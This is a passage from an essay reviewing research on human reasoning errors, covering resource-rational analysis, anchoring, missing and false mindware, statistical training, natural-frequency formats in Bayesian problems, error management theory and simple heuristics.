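Here H is the set of mental procedures a person's brain can carry out, and h is one of them. E is an expected value, u(result) is the utility of the judgment or action the procedure leads to, and the cost is what the person could otherwise have done with the time and mental resources. The best procedure, h*, has the largest difference between the two terms. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, development and learning have already solved this equation for most decisions, often with a simple rule, and that people don't solve it in their heads.

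### When thinking pays

Suppose someone's intuition is right 70 percent of the time and takes no effort, while deliberation is right 95 percent of the time. If a correct answer is worth 10 points, intuition earns 7 points on average and deliberation earns 9.5, before subtracting points for effort. Deliberation is therefore worthwhile only if the effort subtracts less than 2.5 points. If it subtracts 4, this person does better to answer intuitively, even though 30 percent of the answers will be wrong. If a correct answer is worth 100 points, the averages are 70 and 95, so deliberation is worthwhile whenever the effort subtracts less than 25.

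A good policy of this kind can produce poor results in a laboratory. Suppose 70 percent of everyday problems contain no lure, and intuition is right on all of these and wrong on the rest. If people can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, answering at once is their best policy when a correct answer is worth 10 points and deliberation takes effort equivalent to 4 points. But a psychologist who tests them only on problems with a lure will find them wrong every time.

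This defense is weaker for the bat-and-ball problem, because anyone with a real stake in the answer could check it with one addition, which takes far less effort than full deliberation. But most people who take the test have almost nothing at stake, so even a few seconds of checking may not be worth it to them.

Stakes also affect a common mistake in betting on random outcomes. If one option wins 70 percent of the time and the other wins the remaining 30 percent, always choosing the first wins 70 percent of the bets. People tend instead to choose it about 70 percent of the time, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Vul and others that explains this by the time it takes to imagine outcomes. Someone who imagines a single outcome and bets on it will choose each option about as often as it wins. Imagining more outcomes improves each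 bet but leaves time for fewer bets. Imagining only one is best if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome. The best number rises with the stakes, and in experiments people choose the better option more often as the money increases.

### Deriving the anchoring bias

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. When participants then estimated the number of countries, their answers were too close to the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and usually don't adjust far enough away from it.

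Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, asked how much adjustment is worth the time it takes. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it according to how plausible the new value is. With unlimited time, the anchor would eventually stop affecting the estimate. But each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones.

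A simplified example shows how this produces a bias. Suppose a person starts from an anchor that is typically 20 units from the best estimate, and each step of adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. They lose 1 point for each unit of error and 2 points for each step. The first step saves 4 points, the second 3.2, the third 2.56 and the fourth 2.05. The fifth would save only 1.64, so the best policy is to stop after four, with 41 percent of the gap remaining. The person doesn't know how large the gap is on a given problem, so they take four steps every time. An anchor 10 units away then leaves an error of about 4, and one 40 units away leaves an error of about 16. If they lost only 1 point per step, or 2 points per unit of error, the best number of steps would be seven, which leaves 21 percent of the gap.

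The theory therefore predicts that people adjust more when errors are penalized and less when delay is. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this prediction. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten actual departure times and the time a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would depart. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points per second taken, 10 points per unit of error, both or neither.

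In the first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, the researchers provided no anchor and inferred one from the pattern of answers. In the second, with 43 participants, they first asked whether the passenger would depart before or after a certain time. This time served as the anchor, and a later one produced later predictions (12.1 minutes after the scheduled departure on average, against 10.0). The table shows how far participants moved from the anchor toward the correct answer:

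| What cost points | Inferred anchor | Provided anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

The order is as predicted, but the percentages overstate people's bias. The computer drew each "correct" departure time at random from those still possible after the passenger arrived, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than the actual times, which this method would count as too little adjustment. The differences between the rows are better evidence, since departures were about equally unpredictable in all of them.

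These differences show that people respond to penalties, but not that they respond optimally. Someone who habitually thinks too little may still think more when errors cost money. The rows for time penalties alone suggest some overthinking. Accuracy earned nothing in those rounds, so the best policy was to click anywhere at once, yet participants still made some adjustment. But a perfect prediction in the first experiment was worth one cent, so they may have cared more about doing the task properly than about the points. Lieder and colleagues also note that with only two levels of each penalty, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

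### Costs chosen to fit the behavior

A common objection is that a researcher can make almost any behavior look optimal by making the right assumption about the burden of thinking. If someone refuses to deliberate for a prize of 100 in the example above, we can always say that they would give up more than 25 to avoid deliberating. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev warns that their method encourages this, because one of its steps is to revise the assumptions about mental limits when a model fits badly. Rahnev thinks that researchers can support claims about human rationality only with models whose limits they have fixed in advance, and that very few papers test such models.

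Biases in probability judgment illustrate the problem. Another commentary, by Adam Sanborn and others, lists three explanations of them. People may average probabilities instead of combining them correctly, because averaging copes better with noise. They may represent events in a format that takes up less room in the mind. Or they may judge from only a few imagined cases, because imagining more takes time. These explanations assume different and probably incompatible limits, so at least two of them are likely to be wrong, yet each makes the same errors look like a sensible use of limited resources.

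Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental limits are real properties of the brain, which researchers can measure independently. When researchers have to estimate a limit from behavior, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other data. Lieder and Griffiths admit that these limits are still difficult to measure, which makes their models hard to refute in practice. They say they assume optimality to generate hypotheses and don't claim that people are optimal.

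The approach has made at least one prediction that is hard to dismiss as fitted to behavior already observed. Lieder and others had a computer search for the best strategy for choosing among bets whose payoffs were hidden until the participant clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the computer found a strategy that psychologists had not described before, which was to look only at what each bet pays if the likely outcome occurs and take the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy specifically on the problems for which it was optimal. But the task was simple and the experimenters controlled the cost of each click, so the result gives little support to explanations that rely on an amount of effort nobody has measured.

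### Errors when much is at stake

If people save effort only when little is at stake, they should make few avoidable errors when a lot is at stake. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that this prediction is plainly false, citing parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, drunk drivers, and the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies. They add that most readers will remember suffering serious and foreseeable consequences of their own impatience.

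Lieder and Griffiths answer that a procedure only has to be the best on average over all the situations a person might face. It can still fail in some of them, so individual disasters don't show that a different procedure would be better overall. They also suggest that memory may suit the problems of our evolutionary past better than those of the twenty-first century. The first point is a fair reply to anecdotes, especially those about rare lapses. But people who regularly think too little when they know the stakes are high would not be using the best procedure, because a simple rule like "slow down when it matters" would do better.

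But errors at high stakes don't always show a lack of effort. In the earlier example, deliberation raised accuracy from 70 to 95 percent. For someone who has never learned the relevant rule, it might raise accuracy only to 72 percent, so thinking would be worth just 2 even with a prize of 100. To distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of knowledge, researchers need to know both whether people think longer and whether doing so makes them more accurate.

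### The cost of deciding how much to think

Working out the best way to think is itself a computation, and usually a harder one than the original problem. Someone who tried to calculate the value of every possible thought would never reach a decision. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson have proposed a shortcut, which is to look only one step ahead and ask whether the next bit of thinking is worth the effort. This can go wrong when two steps are worth taking together but neither is worth taking alone. In Levesque's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, for example, one has to consider both the case where Anne is married and the case where she isn't, because neither case settles the answer by itself.

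Lieder and Griffiths accept that people need rules of thumb for choosing their rules of thumb, and that even a resource-rational person will therefore sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink. In their theory, evolution and learning do most of the optimizing. This avoids an endless regress of deciding how to decide, but it limits the theory to situations that evolution or learning could have prepared people for. Lieder and Griffiths expect it to apply less well to new environments, rare situations and beliefs that have little effect on a person's life.

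Learning can also stop too early. Kimele Persaud and other developmental psychologists point out that a child with a small working memory may adopt a search method that suits it. As the child's memory grows, a better method becomes possible, but it is unclear what would prompt the child to look for one. An adult could therefore keep a habit that was the best use of their resources only in childhood.

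### Whether people would gain by thinking more

On both views, thinking takes time and effort, people often use low-effort procedures, and these procedures cause systematic errors. More thought would often make answers more accurate on either view, so we can't tell which is right from finding that people do better when made to slow down.

Some of the best measurements suggest that people don't generally think too little. In one type of experiment, people repeatedly judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as possible. Research reviewed by Lieder and Griffiths found that they collect more evidence before answering than is optimal. In research on planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but that figure doesn't show whether they fell short by thinking too little,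 too much or about the wrong things.

Experimenters can calculate the best policy for these tasks, which is much harder to do for a choice of career or a political belief. People also make the dot judgments many times, while many heuristics-and-biases problems are presented once, without feedback, and have an attractive wrong answer. The balance could well differ between the two kinds of task.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people would benefit from thinking more than they do, given the time and effort it takes. They often would if cognitive miserliness is a defect, but if they are close to resource-rational, they already stop at about the point where more thought isn't worth the effort.

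## Missing and false mindware

Thinking longer does little to help someone who has never learned the rule a problem requires. In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, Stanovich gives two broad reasons why people are less than rational: cognitive miserliness, which is a problem of processing, and missing or false mindware, which is a problem of content. He calls the lack of a necessary rule a mindware gap. Someone who scores high on an intelligence test would probably learn the rules of probability quickly, but may never have been taught them.

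One of Stanovich's examples is a virus that infects 1 in 1,000 people. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the people who don't have it. If someone picked at random tests positive, the probability that they have the virus is 1 in 51, or about 2 percent, because out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the others test positive. When people are asked for this probability, their most common answer is 95 percent. Medical staff make this mistake as well as laypeople.

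Sotala's *A Taxonomy of Bias* (2010), which summarizes part of a book by Stanovich, describes a pediatrician who testified that the odds against two cases of infant death syndrome in one family were 73 million to 1. That figure comes from squaring the odds of a single death, about 1 in 8,500, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. The deaths may well not be independent, because children in one family share genes and a home. Either the pediatrician had never learned that squaring the odds requires independence, or the pediatrician didn't think of it.

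### The hospital problem

In an experiment published in 1972, Kahneman and Tversky asked 50 Stanford undergraduates with no background in probability or statistics about a town with two hospitals. The larger has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. The students were asked which hospital has more days over a year on which more than 60 percent of the babies are boys. Although a correct answer could earn them an extra dollar, only ten chose the smaller hospital, which is correct. Twelve chose the larger one, and 28 said the numbers would be about the same.

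The smaller hospital exceeds 60 percent when at least 10 of its 15 babies are boys. There are 32,768 possible sequences of 15 boys and girls, and 4,944 of them contain 10 or more boys, so the probability is about 15 percent. The larger hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of about 7 percent. Over a year, that makes about 55 days for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger. The difference comes from how much the share of boys typically varies:

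standard deviation of the share = 0.5 / √(number of births)

The standard deviation of the share of boys is 13 percentage points for 15 births and 7.5 for 45, so a day with 60 percent boys is ordinary at the smaller hospital and fairly unusual at the larger. This follows from the law of large numbers, which says that the larger a random sample is, the closer its proportions tend to be to those of the population. In the extreme case, a hospital with one birth a day would have over 60 percent boys on about half of all days.

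As with the Linda problem, Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge by resemblance. Sixty percent boys is equally close to the expected 50 percent at either hospital, so it seems equally likely at both. To test this, they asked separate groups how often boys would make up various shares of 10, 100 or 1,000 births, and the groups gave practically identical answers. In fact, a region with 1,000 births a day would have between 45 and 55 percent boys on more than 99 percent of days, while a region with ten births a day would do so on only a quarter of days.

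Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, doubt that people lack the rule altogether. They think most people know intuitively that a larger sample gives a better estimate, but that the hospital problem also requires an idea of how the results of many samples spread out. Evans and Dusoir had written a version that asks only which hospital is more likely to have over 60 percent boys on one day. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer sorted 35 studies by whether they asked about single samples, as this version does, or about many. The median share of correct answers was 76 percent in the six single-sample studies and 33 percent in the other 29, which is what guessing among three options would produce.

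The difference is large, though it comes from only six studies. It is also puzzling, because the answer to one version follows easily from the answer to the other. If the smaller hospital is more likely to exceed 60 percent on any given day, it will probably do so on more days in a year. Many people apparently have part of the knowledge they need but don't see that it applies to the problem.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

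If people reason badly because they lack knowledge, teaching should help. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports four experiments on this. The first had 347 participants, adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs, in five groups. One group read four pages about sampling and the law of large numbers, then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70 percent were blue. Samples of 25 came closer to 70 percent, on average, than samples of one or four. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers. A third group did both, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example, to test whether a reminder would be enough. The fifth had no training.

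Participants then wrote answers to a set of everyday problems, 15 of which involved the law of large numbers. In one of them, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A coder who didn't know what training each participant had received judged whether each answer used a statistical idea at all and, if so, whether it used the idea well. Multiplying the two results gives the share of all answers that were good:

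| Training | Answers using a statistical idea | Good answers among these | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The reminder had no detectable effect, while the full training doubled the share of good answers and caused little overuse of the rule. In seven problems, participants could wrongly complain that a sample was too small. On three of these, about 16 percent of trained participants did so, compared with 10 percent of the others. On the remaining four, there was no sign that training made this mistake more common.

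Participants used statistical ideas in 75 percent of answers about obviously random events such as lotteries, 48 percent of answers about measurable things such as sports results, and 33 percent of answers about personal impressions, such as which college someone would like. When they did use a statistical idea, they used it about equally well in all three areas. Their main difficulty with the less obvious problems was recognizing that chance mattered. Training helped equally in all three areas, even though the worked examples were only about measurable things. A further experiment with 166 undergraduates varied the area the examples came from, and training again helped no more in the area people had trained in than in the others.

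In both experiments the test came straight after the lesson, when the rule was fresh in people's minds. Fong and colleagues therefore telephoned 193 men who were taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half of them in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller presented the interview as a survey of opinions on sports. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that performance varies from year to year and the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year. The share of statistical answers rose from 16 percent at the start of term to 37 percent at the end. It rose from 50 to 70 percent for a question about why the best batting averages are so high early in the season. The course made no difference on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues could not explain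 why.

They also avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training, and warn that a brief lesson may not help with those. The scoring is imperfect because an answer that doesn't mention chance may still be right. Some rookies, for example, may really stop trying so hard. The experiments show how readily people think of chance, which isn't quite the same as how often they are mistaken.

In *Statistical Reasoning*, a comment on a later article by Fong and Nisbett, Ploger and Wilson (1991) object that most college students still didn't apply the training to the problems, even though it produced a statistically significant improvement. The table above supports a similar complaint, since more than half of the answers fell short even after full training. But that training lasted only 25 minutes. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found large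 effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. More specific lessons can also help with some of the hard problems. Truong (2022) taught people to resist the intuitive answer by using Venn diagrams, in which a circle for feminist bank tellers would lie inside the circle for all bank tellers. The benefit carried over to problems like the Linda problem, even when the purpose of the training was not apparent.

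### Knowing a rule without using it

Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, call a mistake an error of comprehension if the person doesn't recognize the rule as valid, and an error of application if they accept the rule but didn't use it. They asked many squash players whether the better player has a better chance in a game to 9 points or a game to 15. All the players knew some statistics, yet most said it made no difference. Kahneman and Tversky then suggested that the better player should prefer the longer game, because unusual results are less likely in a large sample. Nearly everyone agreed at once and admitted the mistake. They had known the rule without thinking of a game as a sample of points. (One of the two questions on which the Michigan statistics course had no effect was also about squash, and asked whether the more talented player should choose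 a five-point or a one-point tiebreaker.)

Stanovich describes a continuum from not knowing a rule to applying it automatically. The squash players had learned the rule only weakly, so they needed a reminder. With enough practice, a person needs no reminder, because a phrase like "15 births a day" makes them wary before they have chosen an answer. Knowledge and the tendency to notice errors are therefore hard to separate. A person may fail to stop and think because they are a cognitive miser, or because they haven't practiced the rule enough for anything to look wrong.

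Another of Fong and colleagues' experiments illustrates the two ends of the continuum. Participants were asked why a businesswoman is usually disappointed when she goes back to restaurants where her first meal was excellent. Only 5 percent of students who had never taken college statistics mentioned chance, compared with 80 percent of scientists at a research laboratory. In a second version, a man who can't read the menu chooses each meal by dropping a pencil on it, and half of the untrained students mentioned chance. But only a tenth of their statistical answers were good, compared with nearly 80 percent of the scientists'. The pencil prompted students to use what they knew about chance, but they still lacked the training to use it well. The scientists probably differed from the students in ability as well as training, so statistics courses probably don't account for all of the difference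 between the groups.

The Linda problem is the clearest evidence that people can know a rule and still break it. The error is to judge that Linda is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. When Kahneman and Tversky's participants compared only those two statements, 86 percent of students without statistical training made the error, as did 50 percent of psychology graduate students. When the statements appeared in a list of eight, over 80 percent of each group made it. Yet when asked to evaluate arguments, 83 percent of the graduate students endorsed the argument that Linda is less likely to be both than to be a bank teller. Only 43 percent of the untrained students endorsed it, although 81 percent of a similar group had accepted the general rule as an abstract statement. The graduate students who made the error had mostly failed to apply a rule they knew,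 while many untrained students understood the rule weakly at best.

Researchers could separate the causes by giving help in stages. They could first let people answer unaided, then warn them that the obvious answer may be wrong, then name the relevant rule, and finally teach it. Someone who first succeeds after the warning had merely failed to check. Someone who first succeeds after hearing the rule's name knew the rule but didn't see that it applied, and someone who succeeds only after the lesson had a mindware gap. Stanovich proposes a related method of comparing problems that place different demands on detection, override and mindware.

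But hints can also teach. Kahneman and Tversky imagine Socrates leading a student through the hospital problem with easy questions. The student agrees at every step and reaches the correct answer, but it is unclear whether they already knew the rule. Fong and colleagues respond that a reminder might make people mention chance more often but shouldn't improve their reasoning about it, and that their training did both.

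Missing knowledge therefore seems to cause a good part of the errors on statistical problems, and poor use of knowledge causes much of the rest. How much missing knowledge contributes to the gap between intelligence and rationality is less certain, because teaching might raise everyone's scores by the same amount and leave just as many intelligent people with below-average scores. To show that it contributes, researchers would need to find that, among people of equal intelligence, those who know the rules make fewer errors, and that this difference in errors shrinks once everyone has learned them.

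### Why false beliefs spread

Other people have learned a bad rule. Stanovich calls false or harmful beliefs and rules "contaminated mindware." For example, many people assume that if they were biased, they could tell by examining their own thoughts. When they find nothing that feels like bias, they conclude that they are being fair. A more intelligent person who relied on the same assumption could search more thoroughly and reach the same conclusion.

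Some harmful beliefs spread because they promise a benefit. According to Sotala, half of Albania's adults fell victim to Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with the money of later ones. A scheme that doubles everyone's money in three months needs twice as much new money each quarter, so after five years it would need about a million times what it took in at the start. But the first investors do get paid, so a cautious person who asks the neighbors will hear good reports.

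Other beliefs last because people can't or won't test them. Some groups that practice female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and few parents would risk testing this. In the 1980s, some psychotherapists thought they could uncover repressed memories of childhood abuse. They assumed that if a patient came to believe she had been abused, she had been, and they sought no independent evidence. The idea spread through professional associations, and courts convicted several people because of it.

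A belief can also become common just because people who hold it pass it on. Stanovich draws on memetics, which treats ideas as things that replicate, somewhat as genes do. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to forward it can spread without benefiting the people who forward it. Religious beliefs that encourage large families can also spread this way, since parents can hand them down to more children.

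This explains how a belief can survive without being true or useful, but it doesn't predict very well which beliefs will. True beliefs often promise benefits too, and people pass beliefs on for many reasons. It is more practical to ask what observation would count against a belief. Stanovich recommends teaching this principle, falsifiability, much more widely as a protection against pseudoscience. It is itself mindware, so people who have never learned it are probably easier to mislead.

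Stanovich suspects that intelligence offers little protection against contaminated mindware, because it is often complicated and may appeal to clever people at least as much as to others. The evidence for this is thin. The Albanian figure covers half of all adults and doesn't show how victims compared with everyone else in ability. Even if fraud victims were unusually intelligent, that might be because able people tend to have more money to invest. The psychotherapists were educated professionals, but their case is only an anecdote.

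The respondents to the Canadian Mensa survey of paranormal beliefs were at least known to have high scores. But they had chosen to join Mensa and to answer the survey, so they may not resemble other intelligent people. One reader of Sotala's summary suggested that Mensa attracts people who value being clever more than they value criticism. Another pointed out that someone who said yes to "biorhythms" might have been thinking of ordinary sleep cycles rather than the theory that fixed cycles starting at birth determine a person's good and bad days.

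The survey's percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 60 percent of Canadians believed in astrology at the time, the 44 percent among Mensa members would suggest that intelligence gives some protection against such beliefs. A better study would put the same questions to a random sample of the population and measure everyone's cognitive ability. It would also measure open-mindedness, which is associated with less superstition, and ask whether people had come across the evidence against their beliefs.

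## Evolutionary mismatch and ecological rationality

Some of the tendencies people rely on when solving problems are innate. Many psychologists trace errors of judgment to the way the human mind evolved, but they make three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One proposed cause of the gap is evolutionary mismatch, the idea that people's surroundings have changed faster than their minds, so traits that natural selection favored in one environment cause errors in another. A strong taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce but is harmful where it is plentiful. Stanovich and West give an example from reasoning, the habit of interpreting a problem in the light of everything one knows. This habit probably served our ancestors well, but modern schools, courts and laboratories often ask people to set background knowledge aside, for instance to judge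 whether an argument with a false conclusion is valid.

Stanovich and West also claim that natural selection favors whatever spreads genes, which isn't always what the person wants. Their clearest example is contraception, which people use to enjoy sex without having children. In their account, Type 1 processing mostly promotes reproduction, while Type 2 processing is better at serving the person's own goals. This conflict could exist even if the environment had never changed.

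The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby claim instead that people reason well when they get information in a suitable form. On this view, many famous errors come from how psychologists pose the problems. Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a decision strategy and the environment where someone uses it.

### When genes and individuals have different interests

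A simple model shows that the choice that gives an individual the most offspring on average can eliminate the gene that causes it. Insects lay their eggs once, either in a valley or on a hill, and then die. In 70 percent of years the weather is dry and only the eggs in the valley survive. In 30 percent the valley floods and only the eggs on the hill survive. An insect that chooses the right place leaves four offspring. For any one insect, the valley is the better choice, with 2.8 offspring on average. But a gene that makes all its carriers choose the valley dies out in the first flood. If a gene instead makes each carrier choose the valley with a probability of 70 percent, the number of carriers grows about 2.8-fold in a dry year and 1.2-fold in a flood. No other probability gives faster growth in the long run.

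People in betting experiments behave much like these insects when they choose each option about as often as it wins. Gigerenzer has argued that this matching can be a stable result of evolution. If so, the habit helped genes spread even though it makes bettors win less often. But the time it takes to imagine outcomes can also explain the behavior, so matching alone doesn't show that evolution is responsible.

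### The same problem in percentages and in counts

The best-known evidence that format matters comes from problems about medical tests. One of those used by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, concerns routine screening for breast cancer at age forty. The probability that a woman has cancer is 1 percent. If she has it, the probability of a positive test is 80 percent, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6 percent. What is the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer? When David Eddy put a similar question to 100 physicians, 95 of them answered between 70 and 80 percent. The correct answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence:

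(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The same problem is much easier when stated in counts. Ten of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those ten test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8 percent.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies, because they come from observing cases one at a time. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who remembers 8 patients who had both a symptom and a disease, and 95 who had only the symptom. She can estimate a new patient's risk from those two numbers. She doesn't have to think about how rare the disease is, because the counts already reflect it. Percentages leave this information out, so anyone who uses them has to put it back by multiplying.

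Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage assume that the mind evolved to work with counts. If so, a person who fails with percentages may still be able to reason statistically, just as a pocket calculator that can't read Roman numerals can still multiply. Cosmides and Tooby propose, more specifically, that some of our reasoning mechanisms evolved to take in frequencies and produce frequencies as answers (as described in Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*).

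To test the effect of format, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg who didn't know Bayes' theorem. Each student attempted every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16 percent of the problems in percentages and 46 percent in counts. Some versions gave only the two figures needed for the final division, such as 103 positive tests and 8 women with both cancer and a positive test. This raised the share of correct answers to 28 percent when problems used percentages, but only to 50 percent when they used counts, where there was less calculation to save.

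Later studies mostly confirm that counts help, but the share of people who succeed with them varies widely. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs with much lower averages than in Salzburg. The results in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* are closer to the original ones, and were better still when a branching diagram showed how the groups divide:

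| Source | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, full problem | 16% | 46% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, two figures only | 28% | 50% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average of many studies | 4% | 24% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, text only | 6% | 42% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, with diagram | 22% | 60% |

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians also answered correctly 46 percent of the time with counts. Other groups do less well. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30 percent of participants understood the results when they were given as counts, compared with almost nobody when they were given as percentages. In three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, only 14 to 17 percent of answers were correct, even though every problem used natural frequencies.

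Small changes of wording may matter as much as the format. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults. With the wording of earlier studies, natural frequencies were hardly better than percentages, and at most 4 percent of participants succeeded with either. The researchers then clarified which group each number referred to, and introduced the false positives with phrases such as "In addition to those 12 women," which hinted that the two numbers should be added. With this wording, 10 to 28 percent succeeded. In one experiment, 87 percent of participants could solve a separate arithmetic problem, so their main difficulty was probably working out what to calculate.

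### Why counts help

The nested sets account is a rival explanation that doesn't rely on evolution. On this account, natural frequencies help because they show which groups lie inside which others. The 8 women with cancer who test positive are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000 screened. Anyone who sees this only has to pick out the two groups with positive tests and add them together. A similar change helps with the Linda problem. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe how people who imagine 200 women fitting Linda's description realize that more of them must be bank tellers than feminist bank tellers.

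If counts help because of how the groups are structured, counts without that structure shouldn't help. Sirota and colleagues tested counts based on a new sample for each group, as in "80 of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 of every 1,000 women without it." Even with the improved wording, only 4 percent of participants succeeded, compared with 23 percent of those given natural frequencies. Percentages of a group don't help either. In a second study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, students solved about one problem in nine whether they were given "1% of women" or a 1 percent probability for one woman.

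Neither result decides between the explanations, because observing cases one at a time also produces nested groups. The explanations differ more clearly over who should benefit from counts. If counts suit an automatic ability that everyone inherited, they should help people who are bad at mathematics or disinclined to think hard. But Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* and found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, likewise found that differences in how people think predict their success on these problems. Both findings suggest that using natural frequencies takes skill and deliberate thought.

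Education also affects which format people use. Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed with natural frequencies had translated them back into probabilities, which made the problem harder. They suggest that German students pick up this habit from years of calculating with probabilities at school. Fenwick and colleagues point out that some people solve the percentage version without help, and that mathematical training seems to make this more likely. So an evolved preference for counts, if there is one, is only part of the explanation.

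Written counts are also a recent invention. The physician in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's example learned from patients she had seen, while the students in their study read a summary on paper, though the arithmetic was the same. According to Sirota and colleagues, people are often good at this kind of inference when they learn the probabilities by seeing cases one after another, and bad at it when they read a description. This fits the idea of mismatch better than the success of written counts does, but practice could also explain it, since people have spent far more time learning from experience than solving word problems.

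### Errors with unequal costs

Even a mind that suits its environment can be wrong most of the time, because some mistakes cost much more than others. In 2000 Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, according to which natural selection favors a bias toward the less costly mistake. Suppose that a rustle in the grass might be a snake. Running from a harmless rustle is a false alarm, and staying when there is a snake is a miss. If p is the probability of a snake, running is better on average when:

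p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a snake does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is better to run whenever the probability of a snake is above 1 percent. Suppose snakes cause 2 of every 100 rustles. Someone who always runs makes 98 mistakes, which do 98 units of harm, while someone who never runs makes only 2 mistakes, which do 198 units. Counting mistakes would make the person who never runs look more rational, even though always running does less harm.

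This reasoning justifies running without justifying the belief that there is a snake, since a person could correctly judge the probability to be 2 percent and still run. To explain a false belief, the theory needs a further reason why people don't separate what they believe from how they act. One possible reason is that a frightened person acts faster than one who weighs the odds. The theory also explains little about the Linda problem, where neither mistake harms the participant.

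In the original theory, how bad an error is depends on how much it reduced our ancestors' reproduction. Haselton and Buss used the theory to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argued that missing a chance to father a child hurt an ancestral man's reproduction more than being rejected did. But for a man who mainly wants to get on well with a colleague, overestimating her interest may well be a worse mistake than underestimating it. The bias could therefore have helped his ancestors reproduce without helping him achieve his own goals.

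### Simple rules and scarce data

Gigerenzer and others have studied fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple rules that use little information. One of them, take-the-best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. A person checks clues in order of reliability, starting with one such as whether either city is a national capital, and decides by the first clue that distinguishes the cities, ignoring the rest. Under resource rationality, such rules would be justified because they save effort. Gigerenzer goes further and argues that ignoring information can make a prediction more accurate, even for someone with unlimited time.

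In investing, for example, a simple rule is to divide one's money equally among the available assets. The economist Harry Markowitz developed a method for calculating the best division from each asset's average return and how returns vary together. With 25 assets, this requires estimating 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances from past data. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 versions of such methods on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than equal division. They estimated that with 25 assets the basic method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to do better than equal division.

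The complex method fails because it treats chance variation in the past as if it were information about the future. A prediction can go wrong in two ways:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

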